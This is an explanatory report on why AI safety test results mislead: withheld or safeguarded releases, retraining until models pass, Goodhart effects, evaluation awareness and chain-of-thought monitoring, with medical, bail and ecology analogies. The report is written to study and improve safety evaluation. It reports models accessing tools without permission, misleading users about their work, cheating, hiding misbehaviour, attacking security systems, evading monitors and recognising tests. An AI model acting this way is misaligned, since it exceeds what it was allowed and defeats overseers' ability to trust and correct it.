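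A later audit covered the kind of error that the first could not find. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public problems of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and flagged 286 for closer review. Engineers judged that lenient tests were the main flaw in 9.4% of the 731, while human-supervised AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 problems that the filter had not flagged.

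If a developer re-examines only the answers that a safety test marked as harmful, it will find some false alarms, and every correction will make the model look safer. To find harmful answers that the test missed, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the answers it passed. Even if they checked 100 and found none that were harmful, up to about 3% of all the passed answers could still be harmful.

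## Release decisions and safeguards that change or hide the outcome

After testing, a developer may withhold a model, which hides what would have happened if it had been released, or release it with extra safeguards, which change what happens. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two separate sources of bias, called selective labels and intervention effects respectively. Both arise because a record contains only the outcome of the action someone chose.

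### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

A judge deciding on bail has to predict what a defendant would do if released before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues examined it in a 2018 study of bail decisions.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain how judges' release decisions mislead a program trained on court records. The program should estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of a new offence (Y = 1) given the facts in a defendant's file (X). The records only let it estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among released defendants (D = 1) with the same facts in their files.

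Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and 40 of them would reoffend if released. The judges also learn things in court that are not in the files, and they release the 50 defendants who seem most reliable. Of those 50, 10 reoffend. The program, trained on the outcomes of those 50, estimates a 20% risk for anyone with this file. If the court then replaced the judges with the program and released all 100, 40% would reoffend.

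Some groups have no observed outcomes because nobody in them is released. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Statistical corrections generally need every kind of case to have some chance of release, so they can't fill this gap without further assumptions. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest accepting the experts' judgement as the outcome wherever experts almost always agree. This is reasonable if the experts are known to be right, but it can't be used to check a safety test, because counting every withheld model as harmful assumes that the test was right.

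### Verification bias in medicine

Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which arises when researchers judge a simple test only on patients who went on to have a more definitive one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) traces it to medical papers from 1978 and 1983.

Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test and 100 of them have the disease. The test flags 80 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Doctors then biopsy everyone it flagged and a random tenth of the others.

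| | All 1,000 people | The 253 people with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people whom the test flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 82 (98%) |
| Healthy people whom the test cleared | 810 of 900 (90%) | 81 of 171 (47%) |
| Flagged people who were ill | 80 of 170 (47%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |
| Cleared people who were ill | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 2 of 83 (2.4%) |

The choice of patients for biopsy makes the test look better than it is at finding disease and much worse than it is at recognising health. The last two rows are correct because that choice depended only on the test result and chance. They would be wrong too if the doctors had also considered symptoms.

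AI developers withhold the models that a test flags, whereas doctors investigate the patients that their tests flag, so the record for AI is distorted in the opposite direction. In the earlier illustration with 200 models, 50 would cause serious harm and the test flagged 40 of those. If developers released every unflagged model and a random ten of the 100 flagged ones, the record would contain about 14 harmful models, only four of them flagged. The test would appear to catch 29% of harmful models instead of 80%. If developers withheld every flagged model, all the harmful models in the record would have passed the test, however good the test was.

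Schubert and colleagues found that patterns among tested patients can be the reverse of those among untested ones. They trained three programs to predict from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. All the patients had undergone catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Given one patient who needed treatment and one who did not, the programs scored the first higher 74% to 77% of the time.

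The researchers then used the programs on patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and compared the scores with serious cardiac events over the next 30 days. When a patient who had an event was compared with one who didn't, the first had the higher score only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers think this happened because doctors seldom catheterise someone with a normal electrocardiogram unless something else, such as severe symptoms, worries them. Among catheterised patients, a normal recording can therefore be associated with a kind of heart disease that the recording doesn't show. Catheterisation is a collider here, as hospital admission was in Berkson's example.

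The outcome was treatment in one group and cardiac events in the other, which could account for some of the drop but probably not all of it. A program trained at another hospital to detect blocked arteries, which are often visible on an electrocardiogram, ranked the same untested patients correctly 71% of the time.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the second mechanism, everyone's outcome is recorded, but precautions have changed some of the outcomes. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Cooper and colleagues reported the comparison in 1997. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later reanalysed one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died.

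One of the original methods produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the data, but according to Caruana and colleagues, it arose because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The 46 facts recorded for each patient did not include intensive care, so no method could separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the treatment. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied that treatment to patients with asthma who needed it.

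The most accurate programs in the project were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. They could have corrected the error about asthma, but they worried more about similar errors they could not see inside the networks, such as one that would arise if pregnant women had also received extra care. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable model to the data, cancer still raised the risk, but chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, and they suspected that extra care was again the cause.

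The explanation for the asthma pattern relies on the doctors' judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that they thought most patients with asthma had "probably" gone straight to hospital or intensive care, and that such patients probably noticed breathing trouble and sought help sooner. Someone who comes in early may be less ill, and so may do better even if sent home. The data therefore can't show how dangerous pneumonia would be for people with asthma without hospital treatment. Caruana and colleagues base their statement that it would be much more dangerous on medical knowledge.

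That knowledge also made the rule look wrong. Most warning signs for AI models are too new for anyone to know as much about them, so an analyst who found that flagged models caused fewer incidents might not question the result.

### How a warning can seem to predict safety

Suppose developers release all 200 models from the earlier illustration, in which 40% of the 100 flagged models and 10% of the others would cause an incident without added safeguards. The developers add safeguards only to the flagged models, preventing 90% of the incidents those models would have caused. Then 4% of the flagged models cause an incident, compared with 10% of the others, so the flag seems to predict safety.

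| Share of incidents the safeguards prevent | Incident rate, flagged models | Incident rate, other models | Apparent meaning of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | Four times the risk |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | Twice the risk |
| 75% | 10% | 10% | No difference |
| 90% | 4% | 10% | Less than half the risk |

The flag was meant to predict risk without the added safeguards, so the right comparison is 40% with 10%. The 4% correctly describes flagged models under current practice, and an insurer might reasonably use it to set a premium. But a developer that used the 4% to decide whether the safeguards were still necessary would probably remove them, and the 100 flagged models would then cause 40 incidents instead of 4.

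No cases are missing from this record, so more data of the same kind would only make the 4% estimate more precise.

Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it was. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients admitted to hospital after their hearts stopped. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, often because doctors had withdrawn life support. If doctors withdraw it because they expect a poor recovery, the patient's death seems to confirm the forecast. Programs trained to treat all such deaths as failures to recover largely learn when doctors stop treatment. An analyst who counts a cancelled AI release as evidence that the warning behind it was right makes the same mistake.

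Several experts estimated how likely each of these patients would have been to recover. Shen and colleagues then compared programs that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well. Some of these programs gave very different probabilities for the patients with unknown outcomes, so performance on the known cases was a poor guide to performance on the others.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

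OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra resembles the asthma case, because the company responded to a warning with precautions that change the outcome. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

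- It can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In one expert-led test, Astra found a way to break out of a browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

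The company released Astra two days later, but most users can't fully use these abilities. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a program to demonstrate an attack. At first, only a group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and the monitors can stop an action that seems unauthorised.

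If Astra causes few serious incidents, the public record will show that it is fairly safe with these restrictions. The rating was about what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so it would be wrong only if Astra lacked that ability. A rating can also be correct if few people would have misused the model without the restrictions, so critics could accept the rating and still argue that the precautions were excessive.

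The same problem can affect comparisons between users. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. If the refusals work well, these accounts could get harmful help from Astra less often than ordinary accounts, just as patients with asthma died less often than other patients. An analyst might then conclude that the company was flagging the wrong people.

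### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is closer to the bail case. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled a release planned for October. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission while working on a task in testing, and it was more inclined than before to mislead users about what it had done.

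This warning is stronger evidence than a high score on a capability test, because the testers saw the model misbehave. We don't know how often it would have done so in ordinary use, or how much harm would have followed.

The two decisions also affect different parts of the record. Astra's Critical rating led to added safeguards, so the record includes a highly capable model whose outcomes were changed by those safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results on staying within its permissions kept it out of the record. If the company keeps making decisions this way, a later study of its released models will include few with poor results on such tests. Because of this range restriction, the study may find little relation between those results and incidents.

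On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Origo notes that the company may use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base, its behaviour could not show whether the earlier warning was right. For example, Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely games tests, but this could mean either that GPT-6.1 Astra would have been fine too or that the company fixed the fault.

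### False alarm or successful precaution

When a developer adds safeguards after a warning and few incidents follow, the low rate alone can't show whether the warning was false. If r is the incident rate without the added safeguards and e is the share of incidents they prevent, the recorded rate is r × (1 − e). The recorded rate would be 4% if r were 40% and the safeguards prevented 90% of incidents, but also if r were 4% and they prevented none. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs separate evidence about r or e.

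Even when analysts know how well safeguards work, a record without incidents is weak evidence that a warning was false. Suppose an analyst thinks a warning is equally likely to be true, in which case flagged models have a 40% risk of causing an incident without safeguards, or false, in which case they have the same 10% risk as other models. If one flagged model without added safeguards caused no incident, the probability of a false alarm would rise from 50% to 60%. If safeguards prevented 90% of incidents, the two risks would fall to 4% and 1%, and one model without an incident would raise the probability only to 50.8%. To be 95% sure of a false alarm, the analyst would need eight flagged models in a row to cause no incident without safeguards, or 96 with them. Developers release too few models like Astra to provide such a record.

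Attacks on the safeguards provide some evidence about e. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of incidents prevented may differ from the share of requests refused, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and the company might notice and stop a persistent attacker, so the true probability could be higher or lower.

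Tests with the safeguards switched off give more direct evidence about r. Before Astra's release, other OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 48% and 0% for a similarly described test.

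These results are good evidence that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack systems on its own initiative, at least in situations like the one tested. They don't measure how much damage a malicious user could do with Astra without the safeguards. Origo reports that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, so a rate of zero in one test may not hold in others.

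The Hugging Face break-in is a rare case where the outcome without a safeguard could be observed. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident is evidence both that the risk was real and that the precautions would have worked. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, and it already knew which attack they had to stop.

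Logs of what the safeguards stopped could also help, provided that someone checks what would have happened next. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, so the number of interruptions could overstate the number of prevented attacks. A small number of interruptions would not prove that there were few attempts, because OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. As in an audit of a safety test, reviewers would therefore need to sample both the sessions that the monitors stopped and those they let through.

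Another possible comparison is between users with different levels of access. The testers who can use Astra's advanced cyber functions face fewer restrictions, so their incident rate should be closer to r. But the company chose these testers, and it intends the later, wider access to be for defensive work. If the testers cause no incidents, that may only show that the company chose them well.

Watching what happens when a developer relaxes a safeguard for its ordinary users would be more informative. A rise in incidents would suggest that the safeguard had been preventing them, as long as the model, its users and the reporting of incidents stayed much the same. OpenAI has so far tightened safeguards instead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came with stricter cyber safeguards, which may hinder some security research.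 If GPT-6.2 Astra causes fewer incidents than GPT-6 Astra, the reason could be a safer model, tighter safeguards or both.

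## Models retrained or chosen until they pass

A developer can also respond to a failed safety test by discarding the model and testing another, or by retraining the model until it passes. The released model has passed the test in both cases, but the chance that it still has a fault can differ greatly between them.

### Discarding failures or retraining them

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 have a serious fault. A test catches 80 of the 100 and never flags a sound model. The developer discards those 80. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 (2.2%) are faulty.

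If the developer instead retrains the 80 until they pass, the result depends on what retraining does. Suppose it repairs the fault in 48 of them (60%) and, in the other 32, removes only the sign that the test detects. All 1,000 models now pass, but 52 (5.2%) are still faulty.

Most of the added risk comes from the retrained models. Of the 920 models that passed on the first attempt, 2.2% are faulty, compared with 40% of the 80 that passed after retraining. An analyst who has only the final results can't tell these groups apart. Running the test again would catch none of the 52 faulty models that remain.

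A test's sensitivity is the share of faulty models it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. If 97% of a group of models pass a test that gives no false alarms, about 2.1% of the models that pass are faulty at 60% sensitivity, compared with 0.03% at 99%. In the example above, retraining reduces the test's sensitivity from 80% to zero.

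| Share of failed models that retraining repairs | Faulty models among the 1,000 that pass | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 60% | 52 | 5.2% |
| 80% | 36 | 3.6% |
| 90% | 28 | 2.8% |
| 97.8% | about 22 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 20 | 2.0% |

Retraining the models that fail leaves the same share of faulty models as discarding them if it repairs 97.8% of them. If p is the share of candidates with the fault and s is the test's sensitivity, this break-even rate is (1 − p)/(1 − ps), here 0.9/0.92. It equals the share of sound models among the 920 that passed at the first attempt, so adding the 80 retrained models lowers the share of faulty models only if a larger share of the 80 are sound. The break-even rate falls as faults become more common, and would be 83% if half the candidates were faulty.

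However, discarding failed models is often impractical because a frontier developer has a few very expensive candidates rather than a thousand. Retraining is also better than releasing the failed models unchanged, since it cuts the number of faulty models from 100 to 52 even at a repair rate of 60%.

### Whether to train against a test at all

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* assumes that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failures during training, the chance probably stays near 10%, because the post assumes a small change is enough to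 make a misaligned model pass.

The post compares this to giving a million pounds to a French speaker. A donor who asks strangers to translate a sentence will probably find one. If the donor advertises the sentence and prize beforehand, anyone can look up the translation.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training against a test can still be better than discarding the models that fail it. The odds that a passing model is sound equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times as likely a sound model is to pass as a faulty one. In the example with 1,000 models, the odds before the test are 9 to 1 and a sound model is five times as likely to pass, so discarding the models that fail gives odds of 45 to 1. Training against the test may make a pass uninformative, but the developer still gets better odds if that training raises the odds before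 the test above 45 to 1.

The reply suggests that this could happen early in training, when a model can't yet work around the test and its values may still be easy to shape. Later, the same pressure might only teach the model to fake a pass. Both arguments are theoretical. Which policy is better depends on the repair rate, and neither argument includes a measurement of it.

The reply also identifies a weakness in discarding models that fail. A developer's candidates share methods, data and staff, so several failures in a row suggest that the method is bad. Suppose the developer thinks its method is equally likely to make 10% or 90% of models faulty, and the test again catches 80% of faults. If the first candidate passes, it has a 17% chance of being faulty. If three candidates fail and the fourth passes, the fourth has a 64% chance of being faulty. To interpret a pass, an analyst therefore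 needs to know how many models failed before it, even if the developer retrained none of them.

### Goodhart's law and overfitting

These problems are examples of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

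In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high score also selects for favourable error, which causes the winner's curse. This happens with any imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to deal with, because one can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a score. A developer that discards failures at random faces mainly this variant.

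The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relation between score and quality. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limits. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as true quality plus error, and shows that the two can be negatively correlated among the top scorers if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. A fairly high score may then reflect both quality and error, whereas an exceptional one is probably almost all error. This reversal can happen even when selectors use only the score. If the error is normally distributed, the law is weak and the reversal cannot happen this way.

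In the causal variant, someone changes the system in a way that breaks the link between score and goal. One form is metric manipulation, in which a person changes only the score, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Retraining that removes the sign of a fault but not the fault has the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example. If informative answers tend to be long, a program that scores answers may learn to favour length, and training for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

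The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, possibly untrue, of people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An AI model would be such an agent if it manipulated a test to serve its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this, but warned that later models might be able to. Retraining can hide a fault even if the model has no such intent, because training rewards any change that produces a pass.

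Overfitting is easier to detect than a hidden fault. An overfitted model does well on the particular questions used in training but not on others like them, so testers can find the problem by asking new questions of the same kind. That may not work for a hidden fault. For example, a test might look for answers in which a coding model admits to taking a forbidden shortcut. If training stops the admissions but not the shortcuts, the model will pass on any number of new tasks. Testers would need a different kind of measurement to find the fault, such as inspecting the code.

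### When fewer visible faults could be a bad sign

In June 2026, after evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described the model's visible faults, which included cheating and concealing misbehaviour, as partly reassuring. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report these faults, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It thought this especially plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to hide evidence of misbehaviour and often reasoned about its evaluation.

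METR's suspicion of models that show few faults is compatible with the ordinary view that a model with fewer faults is safer. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 50% chance of being sound, a 40% chance of having a fault that tests would reveal and a 10% chance of having one that they would miss. If testers find no faults, the chance that the model is sound rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance that it has a hidden fault rises from 10% to 17%. The model is probably safer than it seemed, but the developer doesn't know to guard against any fault it still has.

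There is some evidence that retraining models to pass safety tests can make them safer in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use of a long-running model that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. It also found that one cause of the failures was that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. After training on this ability, a model stayed aligned for longer.

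A repair that addresses a known cause is more convincing than a better score alone, because it gives a reason to expect the improvement to last. But this is OpenAI's own account. If OpenAI's production monitors check for the same signs as its tests, both could miss a hidden fault.

The evidence for real improvement would be stronger if faults fell on measures that nobody used in training, including measures of misbehaviour the developer had not tried to correct. METR's concern would gain support if faults fell only on the tests used in training while incidents in use stayed as common. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of test gaming could result from either repair or concealment, so it can't settle the question. METR says that ordinary pre-deployment testing can't establish whether models have merely become better at evading monitors, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal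 systems.

### Evaluation awareness

A model can also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested, then behave differently later. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI found that this ability increases with each generation of models. Stronger models more easily notice artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Newer models may recognise a test that older ones did not, so evidence that the test predicted older models' behaviour may not apply to newer models.

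In a study published in November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly comparable real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that recognises a test.

In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Their success seemed to depend more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that expected malicious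 instructions might well treat a genuine warning as a trick.

The researchers did not assign these guesses at random, so the difference may partly reflect the test cases themselves. For example, a suspicious-looking warning could lead a model both to guess wrongly and to ignore the warning. The researchers also caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

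The gap varied by about 27 points between models, so a model could score well below another in the test and still do better in use. If every model had done 20 points worse in the test than in use, the ranking would still have been correct. Because the gap is so uneven, the test score alone is a poor estimate of how often a model will respect warnings in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes two ways to measure behaviour besides fixed tests: monitoring models during training and deployment, and auditing them by searching for failures.

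Keeping only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test wouldn't remove the effect. It would leave between 16% and 43% of the runs in this study, and the most realistic cases would probably be overrepresented among them. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI warns that metagaming, its term for reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task, may stop being legible in a model's written reasoning as training continues.

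### Measurements kept out of training

Developers can preserve the value of a measurement by not training on it. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose a second measurement catches 80% of faults, including those that retraining has hidden from the first test. It would find about 42 of the 52 faulty models, and discarding them would leave 1.1% of the rest faulty. If the second measurement relied on the same signs as the first test, it might find none. If the developer retrained the 42 models until they passed the second measurement, that measurement would lose value just as the first test did.

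The main measurement developers try to protect is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may reveal things, such as an intention to misbehave, that training discourages a model from showing in its answers. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag suspicious cases. If developers also rewarded models for harmless-looking reasoning, models could learn to leave such intentions out.

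OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful work. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines for this stage state that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. They also recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. However, if a developer retrained a model until it mentioned tests rarely enough, the model might still recognise them without mentioning them.

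Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders accidentally saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's analysis of these accidents made the company less concerned about them individually, and the review mostly agrees with that analysis. But in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI says it would expect enough pressure of this kind to make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring, and it has kept its policy of avoiding such grading.

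Keeping graders from reading a model's chain of thought may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect signs that monitoring is getting harder: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control what they write. Base models that predict text better tend to do better without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over it. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A clean chain of thought would then become weaker evidence of safety.

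Outside assessors have begun to examine how OpenAI trains and tests its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards and whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo will have access to selected model versions saved during training and to records of training interventions, which could show how OpenAI responded to earlier failures. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,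 had promised.

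## Warning signs judged by past failures and reported incidents

After an AI system causes harm, investigators look through its record for signs that people missed, and they usually find some. This search can show what share of failures came after a given sign. But a developer deciding whether to stop a test or delay a release needs to know how often a failure follows the sign, which also depends on how often the sign appeared and nothing went wrong.

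### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1% of cases fail, and a warning sign appears in 90% of failures and 10% of non-failures. Among 10,000 cases, the sign would appear in 90 of the 100 failures and 990 of the 9,900 non-failures. An alarm based on the sign would go off 1,080 times, and 90 of those alarms, or about 8%, would be correct.

The next table shows how often the alarm would be right under other assumptions. The sign appears in 90% of failures throughout.

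| Share of cases that fail | Sign in 10% of non-failures | Sign in 50% of non-failures | Sign in 90% of non-failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 1% | 8% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

An investigator who has examined only failures knows that 90% of them showed the sign, but can't tell which cell of the table applies. In the last column the sign is worthless, because failures are no more common among cases with the sign than among all cases.

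An alarm that is right 8% of the time may still be worth having. In the first example, only about 0.1% of the cases without the sign fail. If a check would reliably prevent the failure, it is worth doing whenever it costs less than 8% of the damage the failure would cause.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that rising market variability preceded every known financial crash, but also found seven strong rises that no crash followed. Someone who studied only the crashes would have missed these false alarms and overestimated the signal's reliability.

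Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this kind of mistake to one in a California criminal trial. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But even when an innocent person is very unlikely to match, someone who does match may well be innocent. If 12 million innocent people could have been suspects, a match alone would leave about a 50% chance of innocence. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

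### Chance collapses with apparent warnings

Boettiger and Hastings wrote about ecosystems, such as lakes and fisheries, that can collapse suddenly from one state into another. According to a widely used theory, an ecosystem approaching a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from disturbances. Its measurements then vary more widely (a higher variance), and each one resembles the one before it more closely (a higher autocorrelation). Researchers had looked for these two signs in records of past collapses. But a collapse can also happen by chance in stable conditions, and those records may include some collapses of that kind.

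Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population to see what such cases would look like. The population dies out if it falls below a critical size and otherwise tends to return to a larger, stable size. They kept conditions constant, so the population was not approaching a tipping point and a sound method should have given no warning. The population collapsed by chance in 266 runs. The preprint gives the total number of runs as 1,000 in one place and 20,000 in another. The larger number fits better with its statement that only 1% of simulations collapsed this way.

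For each of the 266 runs, they took a stretch of 500 measurements that ended just before the collapse, while the population was still above the critical size. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window of 250 measurements. They measured whether each sign was rising with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a series that always rises and −1 for one that always falls. For both signs, τ tended to be higher in the collapsed runs than in the full set of runs. A second model with two stable states showed the same effect.

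The signs rose because chance can bring the population down to the critical size only through a quick series of steps in the same direction. A slower decline is unlikely to get that far, since the population tends to return more strongly the further it strays from its stable size. The quick steps make neighbouring measurements similar, which raises autocorrelation, and spread the measurements out, which raises variance.

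Boettiger and Hastings argue that the later collapse of these populations does not show that the warnings were right. They say a collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast, because the population still tended strongly to return to its stable level. In their model, the chance of a future collapse depends only on the current population, so a rising trend does not improve a forecast based on an accurate count of the animals.

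Drake argued in a response that the pattern could still help forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) tested this in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* by selecting runs with a large swing instead of a collapse. They used the same population model and another that can't collapse because it has only one stable state. From 20,000 runs of each, they kept the few hundred with a large enough swing. Both signs tended to rise before the swing in both models, so the pattern can't distinguish a coming collapse from a harmless swing.

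The follow-up also explains why rare swings are fast. The average wait for a swing of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), where σ is the strength of the random disturbances, but the swing's duration grows only as log(L/σ). If we ignore constants, raising L from 2σ to 3σ makes the wait about 150 times as long but the swing only about 1.6 times as long.

Analysts can't easily solve the problem by dropping the last stretch of data, because they don't know exactly where the chance swing began and an earlier cut-off would also weaken any real signal. In the 2012 study, a method that fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point gave no false alarms in the 266 runs, though Boettiger and Hastings caution that it may still be vulnerable to the same bias.

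### Systems that always give false alarms

Some systems produce these signs even when nobody has selected the cases. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, took 12 simple curves of growth and decay, none of which can tip, and added two kinds of random noise to each. Variance and autocorrelation both rose clearly in 11 of the 24 combinations. (The article's text puts the total at 22, but its tables list 24.)

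The shape of the curve explains most of this. When the noise had a constant size, the seven curves that gave false alarms were the seven steepest at or near the end. A steeper curve changes more within each window, so the trend adds to the variance. When Jäger and Füllsack subtracted the trend, every false alarm disappeared. The same correction removed an apparent warning from the global surface temperature record.

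Jäger and Füllsack also note that studies which find no warning signs are rarely published. A review of the literature may therefore overstate how often the signs precede a collapse, even if each study is sound.

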